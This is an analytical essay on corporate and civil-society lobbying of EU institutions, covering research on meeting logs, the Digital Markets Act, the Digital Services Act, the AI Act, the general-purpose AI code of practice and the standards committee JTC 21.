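Both problems would make access look more powerful than it is, while requests made in private make it look less powerful. A group that gets what it wants before the Commission publishes its draft has nothing left to ask for, so its success doesn't appear in the data. Only 14% of the organisations that met the Commission commented on any of these regulations. Wiedemann gives an example from 2014, when the Commission was considering a high-speed road test for car emissions. Volkswagen told the Commission in an email that topics such as high-speed tests "must be deleted," and the test disappeared from the proposal. The public learned of the email only through freedom of information requests. Neither a meeting log nor a comparison of drafts with comments would have revealed it.

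Regular contact with senior officials probably helps a group somewhat at the comment stage. How much it helps before that stage is unknown, but its effect there could easily be more important.

### Money and share prices

Wiedemann studied what companies gain from meetings, using 3,611 Commission meetings with large listed European companies between 2014 and 2019. Of the 779 companies in the sample, 253 had at least one meeting. Around the meeting dates, these companies' shares rose 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected from overall market movements. But companies have some control over when they meet officials, so the meetings may not have caused the rise.

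The vote for Brexit in June 2016 provides a better test, because it came as a surprise. Companies that had lobbied the Commission lost more value the next day than companies that hadn't. Wiedemann takes this to mean that their EU connections had become less valuable. But companies that lobby in Brussels may also have had more business at stake in Europe.

The strongest results concern grants and contracts. Companies are more likely to meet commissioners from their own country, and Wiedemann uses this to estimate how much extra funding the meetings bring. Among companies that didn't lobby, sharing a nationality with the commissioner made about a tenth as much difference to funding, or less. This suggests that commissioners weren't simply favouring companies from home, which would invalidate the method, and makes it fairly believable that meetings lead to funding.

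Wiedemann's evidence on regulation is only indirect. When a commissioner proposed a new rule, the shares of companies that had met that commissioner in the previous year sometimes did better than those of other companies, especially if the rule was likely to pass quickly and with few changes. This shows what investors expected. They may have been right, but a company may find a rule harder to influence than a grant to itself, because a rule usually covers a whole industry and more people try to change it.

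### When citizen groups beat business

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, find that business loses more often than citizen groups do, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They studied 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, the officials placed each group's position, the final outcome and what would have happened without a new law.

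A group's score is its distance from the no-law position minus its distance from the outcome. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no tighter limits (position 0), which was also what would have happened without a law. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (position 100). The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels, which the official placed at position 75. The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

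Across all the issues, 65% of citizen groups came out ahead and 12% lost. For business, 39% came out ahead and 44% lost. The gap remained when Dür and colleagues allowed for a group's expertise, its number of allies and how far its position was from the Commission's.

This result depends heavily on the baseline, because a law can leave business worse off than no law would and still be weaker than the Commission wanted. Dür and colleagues measure from no new law, which was the ideal outcome for 36% of the business groups, so the best score those groups could get was zero. Although citizen groups gained more, the typical outcome was still closer to what business wanted. The Commission's own position was typically stricter than the outcome, so business would probably have looked much more successful if Dür and colleagues had measured from there, as Logeart measures from the published draft.

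The two studies also cover different kinds of rule. Most of the laws in the 2015 study had attracted some press coverage, and Parliament could amend most of them. Dür and colleagues found that business did better on issues with less conflict between groups (an average score of about +10, compared with −9 on more contested issues) and where Parliament had only a limited role. The regulations in Logeart's data are mostly obscure, and the Commission writes them without a vote in Parliament on the text, so business should do best on these.

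The 2015 study starts from the Commission's proposals, so it can't count any laws that business stopped the Commission from proposing. In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this first among the possible objections to their own finding. In *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, they make the softer claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

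Stevens's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* examined the earlier stage, when the EU decides what to take up, across 56 issues, using 185 interviews and 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than business at this stage, but only when they got media attention. One of the two measures of influence relied on groups' opinions of their own success, which is a weakness because campaign groups and companies may have different reasons to exaggerate.

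Dür and colleagues argue that citizen groups win because they and the Commission usually both want more regulation, while business defends the status quo. If the Commission instead proposes cutting rules, business becomes its natural ally and citizen groups have to defend existing law. Stevens warns that business may regain its advantage now that simplification is high on the EU's agenda.

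## Lobbying meetings on the EU's platform laws and the AI Act

Companies and trade associations had three quarters of the European Commission's logged meetings about the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU still adopted both laws in 2022, with binding duties that the largest platforms had lobbied to weaken. The DMA covers "gatekeepers," the very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers, and bars them from practices such as ranking their own products above a competitor's. The DSA sets rules for how online services handle illegal posts, advertising and recommendation systems.

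### Who met officials about the platform laws

Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) counted lobbying meetings on the EU's platform laws by searching the Commission's log from late 2019 to mid-2021 for terms such as "DSA" and "platform regulation." Their report, *The Lobby Network*, was published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl.

| Who met the Commission | Contacts | Share |
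|---|---|---|
| Companies | 132 | 49% |
| Trade and business associations | 70 | 26% |
| NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions | 52 | 19% |
| Consultancies, think tanks, public bodies and others | 17 | 6% |

Google had the most meetings, with nine. Facebook had seven, and so did the consumer organisation BEUC.

Some of the industry lobbying was for strict rules, though, because newspaper publishers, hotels and smaller online shops feared the big platforms. Among the 15 most frequent visitors, Google, Facebook and Microsoft had 22 meetings in total, while the media group Schibsted and two publishers' associations had 15.

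The biggest platforms got more senior meetings. Meeting logs don't record refusals, but *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) describes emails that include one. The European Holiday Home Association, which lobbies for short-term rentals, asked to meet Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy. Officials said her diary was full and offered a more junior member of her cabinet instead. Vestager had met Google, Facebook and Microsoft in person earlier that year.

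Members of the European Parliament logged 613 meetings on the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Agence Europe's *A report by Corporate Europe Observatory highlights weight of lobbying*. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had 66 of them, about 11%, not counting meetings with groups they helped to fund. One such group, Allied for Startups, campaigned against parts of the DSA with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Microsoft. The group denies that sponsors influence its positions, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals.

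### What the platforms won and lost

The big platforms said publicly that they supported new rules, but in their submissions on the DMA, Google, Facebook and Apple asked the Commission to look at each company's conduct case by case instead of imposing duties that apply automatically. Bank and colleagues argue that this would have defeated the purpose of the law, which was to set general rules in advance.

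On the DSA, Google asked national governments to oppose Parliament's plan to open platform data to researchers from non-profit groups, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech tried to stop data access for NGOs and public scrutiny* (2022). Google also opposed bans on advertising based on people's online behaviour, even for minors, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up last-minute lobbying efforts to mitigate impacts*.

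| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case assessment under the DMA | Google, Facebook, Apple | Mostly refused: the duties bind every gatekeeper, though the Commission can specify how to meet some of them |
| A DMA that covers only the largest platforms | Spotify, Airbnb | Granted, through high thresholds for revenue and users |
| Exceptions to opening up app stores | Apple | Partly granted: Apple must allow rival stores but may protect the security of its devices |
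| No ban on behavioural advertising | Google | Granted for most adults; refused for minors and for targeting by sensitive traits such as religion |
| No access to platform data for non-profit researchers | Google | Mostly refused: non-profits that do research can qualify |
| A right to block particular researchers | Google | Refused: regulators vet researchers, though a platform can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets |
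| No general liability for what users post | Google, Meta | Granted, provided that a platform acts once it knows about illegal content |

A large share of meetings was not enough to stop either law from passing in its final form. Tarrant and Cowen, in *The Limited Success of Big Tech Lobbying in the EU*, conclude that the main provisions of the DMA survived despite the platforms' heavy spending. They argue that companies gain influence in Brussels when officials trust their information and other businesses vouch for them, and that the platforms had neither advantage. Many European companies were afraid of them, and only a few small member states depended on them for jobs and investment. Cowen is a lawyer who acts for the platforms' opponents, and the two describe the poll of Brussels insiders behind some of these claims as unscientific. But the text of the DMA mostly supports their claims.

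The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission order structural changes at a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules, although it offers no quick route to a break-up. SOMO's claim that the platforms got break-ups removed from the law's penalties is therefore not quite right.

Kausche and Weiss argue in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that the platforms prevailed on the DSA. They used 214 documents, including minutes of lobbying meetings, to trace how Google and Meta influenced the law between 2020 and 2022. They identified 13 meetings that the offices of the two commissioners responsible held with Google, and 11 with Meta. In their account, the two companies replaced the idea of legal liability for harmful content with a vaguer idea of responsibility, and kept control over how to put the rules into practice. Even the ban on targeting minors may do little,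 because it applies only when a platform is reasonably certain of a user's age and doesn't require the platform to find out.

Kausche and Weiss call the result "weak regulatory capture," which Carpenter and Moss define as a law that benefits the public, but less than it should have. It is hard to decide how much the public should have gained. Kausche and Weiss compare the DSA with the ambitions of 2019, when greater liability seemed likely. Yet some digital rights groups also wanted to keep the liability exemption, because a platform that fears lawsuits tends to delete lawful posts. The Commission gave a similar reason for keeping the ban on requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. So the exemption was a lobbying success for Google and Meta, but it did not obviously harm the public.

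Gorwa and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of the platforms' lobbying. The DSA consultation alone drew 2,863 responses, and governments, parties and Commission departments all had their own aims. Gorwa and colleagues also warn that campaign groups tend to write about companies' lobbying successes and not their failures. That warning applies even more to the AI Act, where most of the detailed evidence comes from a single campaign group.

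### Who answered the AI consultations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems into tiers by the risk of their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants. Chatbots and deepfakes mainly had to be labeled as AI, and most other systems faced no new requirements. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the system of checks for high-risk AI to EU product safety law.

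Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission consulted the public in 2020 on a policy paper about AI. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the consultation received 1,215 responses: 406 from individuals, 352 from business, 160 from civil society, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. Business sent 29% of the responses, 2.2 times as many as civil society. A 2021 consultation on the proposal itself received 304 comments.

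Such breakdowns assume that organisations of the same type want similar things. Di Porto, Fantozzi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mining EU consultations through AI*, which compared 830 responses to consultations on the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one response but rare in the rest, and with BERT, a language model that can detect similar meanings in different words. Responses from small and medium-sized companies had little in common on either measure, even though the Commission had treated these companies as one group. An official who reports what "small business" thinks may therefore be overlooking real disagreement.

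The study doesn't compare the responses with the final laws, so it can't show who got what they wanted. Respondents who use similar wording may also disagree. Google and a publisher, for example, could both write at length about search rankings and want opposite things. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) add in *Traceable by Design* that the method groups whole documents and doesn't link a position to the passage that expresses it. An earlier analysis, Di Porto (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and competition law*, came closer to measuring attitudes. It found that in comments on the DMA and DSA, medium-sized and large organisations used the term "self-regulatory" more favourably than small ones did.

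### Who got the AI meetings in 2023

The mix was very different in meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted meetings on AI in 2023, when Parliament and the member states were settling the final text:

| Officials | Meetings on AI | With business | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

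The remaining Commission meeting was with academics or a research institute. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release gives the business shares as 66% and 86%, apparently rounded down.

Senior Commission officials thus had seven meetings with business for every one with civil society. Academic and research institutions, which had sent 152 responses in 2020, got one meeting. A written response costs much less than a trip to see a commissioner's adviser, so some difference between who writes and who gets meetings is unsurprising. But business had only 62% of the meetings that commissioners and their cabinets held on all subjects between 2019 and 2024, so the meetings on AI favored business more than the Commission's meetings usually did.

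Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its method is worth checking. For meetings with members of the European Parliament, it used data that the website Parltrack had collected from members' declarations by 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting if the title or related field mentioned AI in any language. It then used public information to sort the visitors into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies, and left the category blank if it found none.

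The count covers meetings on AI in general, although the press release describes them as meetings on the AI Act. The Parliament count also stops two months before the final deal, so it misses the most intense weeks of the negotiations. Researchers also had to decide how to classify groups such as a think tank that takes money from Google. Bias in these decisions probably wouldn't change the results much. Even if a tenth of the meetings classified as business were misclassified, business would still have had about 60% of Parliament's meetings and 78% of the Commission's.

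A later article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives the corporate share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023 as 78%. Meetings late in the year may have been more balanced, or the group may have changed how it counted. Either way, 78% is the safer figure for the whole year.

### The exemption from the high-risk rules

Under the Commission's proposal, an AI system was automatically high-risk if its purpose fell within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement. Many companies objected. Uber told the Commission that it was wrong to classify every AI system used in employment as high-risk without looking at the individual case. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to the treatment of systems that categorise people by biometric features. Large technology companies had already lobbied during the drafting for the right to assess their own high-risk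 systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023).

The rule changed at every stage:

| Stage | Treatment of a system in a listed area |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Always high-risk |
| Member states' position, December 2022 | Not high-risk if its output plays only an accessory part in a decision |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | High-risk only if it poses a significant risk of harm; a provider that thinks it doesn't must notify an authority, which can object |
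| Final law, 2024 | Not high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as a narrow procedural one; the provider decides, documents its reasons and registers the system |

Microsoft welcomed Parliament's exemption but not the duty to notify. It argued that authorities lacked the staff to handle the notifications, and that companies should do the assessment internally and show it to officials on request. More than a hundred civil society organisations wanted the exemption removed because it let companies decide for themselves whether the law's main requirements applied to them. Parliament's own legal service agreed with much of this criticism, writing that the compromise "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" and seemed to conflict with the aim of the act. The negotiators still agreed to the exemption in principle in late October 2023.

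Microsoft got most of what it asked for. A provider that uses the exemption doesn't have to notify an authority and wait for a possible objection, and only has to hand over its assessment if an authority requests it. It does have to enter the system in an EU database, though the Commission proposed dropping this duty in its 2025 Digital Omnibus. Civil society groups failed to get the exemption removed, but it is narrower than the companies wanted. It never covers systems that profile people, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

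Some kind of exemption is easy to defend on technical grounds. A program that converts job applications into a standard format is used in hiring, but it is less dangerous than one that ranks the applicants. It is harder to explain on technical grounds why providers should decide, without prior review, whether their own systems qualify. The negotiators chose to trust providers with that decision against their own lawyers' advice, which makes the choice better evidence of influence than the exemption itself. It still doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause, because governments had their own reasons to want fewer systems in the high-risk tier, including the cost of supervising them.

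### The duties on general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Its tiers depended on what a system was for, and these models can be used for many different tasks. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out the details later.

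In March 2023 the two members steering the AI Act through Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs logged 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month Corporate Europe Observatory counted that year. By June, Parliament had settled on milder rules, under which providers of "foundation models" would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Companies whose models generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

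Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the retreat to lobbying, and the timing is consistent with that. But the conservative member Axel Voss had also objected that the March proposal would cover many harmless activities, and Benifei and Tudorache needed a majority.

The companies then turned to the Commission and the member states. OpenAI and Microsoft had long argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side and added Meta's suggested wording in a fourth column. Few NGOs could have produced such a document. Microsoft was also unusually well informed. On 13 October 2023, it told governments that the law should cover only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were discussing a special tier for such models.

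Civil society groups thought even Parliament's version was too weak. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that it covered these models much less broadly than earlier drafts had. Researchers at Stanford University checked existing models against Parliament's proposed duties and found that most providers did not meet them, especially those on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Supporters could cite this finding to argue that the law was needed, while the companies could use it to argue that the duties were too demanding.

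Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. The final law requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also write technical documentation, although providers of many open-source models are exempt. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

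| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI, not models | OpenAI, Microsoft, the German start-up Aleph Alpha | Refused |
| Limit the duties to the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly granted: the heaviest duties apply only to these models |
| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused, though a summary is enough |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft; the US government wanted only "sufficiently" independent ones | Mostly granted: providers run their own tests, but the Commission can appoint experts |
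| Report energy use instead of wider environmental impact | Microsoft | Granted |
| Exempt text chatbots from telling people that they are AI | Google, Microsoft | Refused |
| Risk assessment for all foundation models | Parliament, civil society | Refused for most models |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks them, so SOMO overstates the companies' success when it writes that self-regulation through codes of conduct prevailed. How much the duties require in practice depends partly on a voluntary code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory later accused large technology companies of pressing for a weaker code, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

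The companies' gains were also less durable than they first looked. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that GPT-4 was the only model above the computing threshold. Developers have since trained much larger models, so the threshold now covers the leading models of several companies.

### The start-ups and their governments

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented these duties from becoming law by opposing binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory blamed American technology companies in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), but its later research gives more weight to two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

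Hardly any of Aleph Alpha's and Mistral's lobbying would appear in an EU meeting log. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder also met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat. Mistral had 22 employees and an adviser, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. O had called for more regulation while in office but later argued that the rules would effectively prevent Europeans from building large language models. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards about making a suggestion one week and hearing the state announce something based on it the next. In Brussels, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, about two months after its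 founding, but that meeting alone would have given little idea of the company's importance.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the start-ups' lobbying was decisive. Polu's account is unusually direct evidence that one founder got a hearing, but Polu has reason to be proud of it. The governments also had their own motives, as both wanted a national AI industry that could compete with American companies. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's run of meetings, an internal memo from the German economy ministry recommended raising the ministry's profile on AI. The company may have persuaded ministers, or given them arguments for something they already wanted to do. *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis on lobbying of the member states, can't settle this because it assumes from the start that the lobbying had influence.

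The journalist Luca Bertuzzi suggested that the start-ups may also have been useful to American companies. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and people involved in the negotiations recalled that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making much the same arguments. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Microsoft and Mistral coordinated their lobbying.

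Companies' allies seem to explain the results on these laws better than their meetings do. On the DMA, publishers, hotels and other European businesses opposed the big platforms, which few governments had much reason to defend. On the AI Act, European start-ups wanted much the same as Google and Microsoft, and the EU's two largest member states sided with them. This fits Dür and colleagues' finding that business does better when interest groups disagree less. Three laws are too few to establish a pattern, but in the autumn of 2023 the French government's position was a better guide to what would happen to the duties on AI models than the Commission's meeting log.

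## Who was heard on the AI code of practice and technical standards

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," but it doesn't specify exactly which risks they should test for or who should do the testing. It also requires high-risk systems to be accurate without setting a level of accuracy. Thirteen outside experts filled in these details for general-purpose models in a code of practice, written between September 2024 and July 2025. A committee with more than 200 registered experts is doing the same for high-risk systems by writing technical standards.

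The Commission's meeting log covers little of this work, because it lists only meetings between officials and outside groups. The 13 experts weren't officials, and the standards committee belongs to two private organisations. A company could therefore spend months arguing over the wording of a rule without adding an entry to the log.

### How the experts drafted the code

Legislators kept the AI Act broad so that new technology wouldn't make it obsolete, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but they take years, and the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code of practice as a way for companies to comply while standards bodies write the standards. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't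 sign has to show by other means that it meets the law, and may face closer scrutiny.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, ran the process and appointed the 13 experts to lead four working groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could attend meetings and send written comments. The experts held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models.

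### Workshops for some, upvotes for others

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl in spring 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobbying papers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. European developers such as Mistral were also on the list. The other 350 or so organisations in the process could not attend. Insiders said the organisers had promised to share the minutes but never did.

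The meetings open to everyone were much more tightly controlled. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. During the meeting, participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react to speakers with emojis.

Voting should have helped civil society, because model providers were fewer than a tenth of the organisations taking part, but it is hard to organise votes among strangers. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

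Kroet's report that other groups were mostly limited to upvoting applies to the meetings. These groups could also comment in writing on each draft, and Logeart's study of EU regulations suggests that detailed written comments sometimes change a text. Companies had an advantage in written comments too, because the deadlines were short and many campaign groups had only one or two people following the process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

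Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels." The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants couldn't attend. The Commission could have better defended the process by citing the AI Act, which says that the AI Office may invite model providers to help draw up codes and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the process could be seen as a compromise, because it included civil society when the law didn't require it.

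Providers also have information the experts needed, such as how long a safety test takes. That is a good reason to hold workshops with them, but it doesn't justify keeping the minutes from everyone else or explain why civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers were telling participants that only minor changes were possible.

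In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the number of participants, but the developers had far more direct contact with the people writing the text.

Contact may have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025 and may have been well placed to know, but the article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the companies or describe the meetings. If the claim is right, this access probably mattered more than the Slido votes, because the experts were by then settling the final wording.

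### The consultancies behind the process

The AI Office also hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to help run the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover. Wavestone helps French businesses adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can give input on its research priorities.

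In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that they argued the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission had previously cancelled a competition consultancy's contract to study EU merger policy over a similar concern, that people might see the result as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023).

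Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium mostly handled communications and prepared meetings, but also reviewed or summarised the written comments. Summarising matters a great deal when 13 people have to absorb comments from 1,000 participants. Nobody has shown that the summaries favoured the consortium's clients. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but he thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared them. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two contractors didn't reply.

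### What changed between the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory's report came out before the code was finished, so its evidence of weakening comes from the second and third drafts. The final text kept some of those changes and partly reversed others:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | July 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that providers must assess | Moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration" | Still off the compulsory list, but providers must look for risks to fundamental rights |
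| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and terms of use that ban infringing uses |

Google and Microsoft got much of what they wanted on discrimination. Both sent papers to member states asking, in identical wording, for it to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that they coordinated, although they may have copied from the same trade association. The July text requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider a wider set of possible harms,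 including harms to fundamental rights such as discrimination, and decide for themselves which are systemic.

The legal argument for the change is that the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the same definition lists effects on fundamental rights among the harms that count. The law could be read either way, and the experts moved to the reading that Google and Microsoft preferred. This was a lobbying success on a disputed question of values rather than a technical correction.

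Copyright was the most contested subject. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter, and Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof. Dropping the measure on other people's datasets clearly benefited providers, because authors often can't find out whether a company trained a model on their work. The measure on infringing output shifted back in authors' favour at the end. Soder and Prović also point out that following the copyright chapter doesn't guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

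The experts held firmer on outside evaluation. Microsoft had mostly succeeded in keeping compulsory checks by independent experts out of the AI Act, but the third draft of the code asked companies to get an independent assessment before releasing a model, unless they could deem it sufficiently safe. The July text still calls for outside evaluators, unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. These exceptions could turn out to be wide, but a company that signs the code accepts more outside testing than the law requires.

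Other provisions got weaker. Earlier drafts had protections for whistleblowers, but the final text refers only to the existing EU directive, which Soder and Prović think probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States.

The code may require less than the AI Act on energy. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman closed its inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

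### The experts and the threat not to sign

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, an arrangement meant to stop any one group from controlling it. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of large technology companies. Soder and Prović see this arrangement as a possible improvement on ordinary standard-setting, where fees keep smaller groups out, though they warn that including everyone can end up being only for show.

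The experts' own views may explain some of what looks like the effect of lobbying. Researchers who worry about engineered pandemics and loss of control would have put those risks on the compulsory list whatever Google wanted. The companies also had influence before the drafting began. The code's central duty, to write a safety framework, closely resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily, though the code is more specific. The AI policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had described this kind of influence, in which companies promote their own safety practices as the default for regulators.

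The providers' strongest advantage was probably that the code needed their signatures. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the code would be "a joke," so the drafters had to offer "enough to get them to sign." No campaign group could make a comparable threat, and fairer workshops would not have changed that. The process continued after Reporters Without Borders walked out.

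Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had more power than it used. The AI Act allows it to give a code general validity through an implementing act, so it could have adopted the measures, or stricter ones, without any company's signature. To do so, it would have had to be willing to confront the US government, whose mission to the EU had sent a letter objecting to the code.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta, any of the large Chinese developers, or Apple, which had been invited to the provider workshops. The number of signatures suggests that the companies found the text tolerable, but they had to comply with the AI Act anyway, and signing was the easier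 route. The signatories now have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code.

### How CEN and CENELEC write a standard

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, depend on standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. A European standard that supports a law goes through five steps:

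1. The Commission sends a request that sets out which legal requirements need a standard.
2. National standards bodies appoint experts to a technical committee, and the experts draft the text by consensus.
3. The committee puts the draft out for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the legal presumption of compliance apply.

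The committee for AI is called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. The Commission sent its request in May 2023 and revised it in 2025. The work includes decisions that engineers can't settle by measurement. A standard for hiring software, for example, might have to specify how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubts that either the law or the standards will answer the hardest questions of this kind.

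The European Commission has no vote in the committee, but it says in its reply to the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the work as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and scope. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard on managing AI, because the standard's concept of risk was fundamentally different from the AI Act's. Even if industry experts dominate a committee, they may fail to get a weak standard past this review.

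### Who sits on the AI committee

There are no official figures on the committee's membership, and the unofficial ones conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory's count, reported by Euronews in January 2025, put civil society at 9% of members. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. In a letter that month, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

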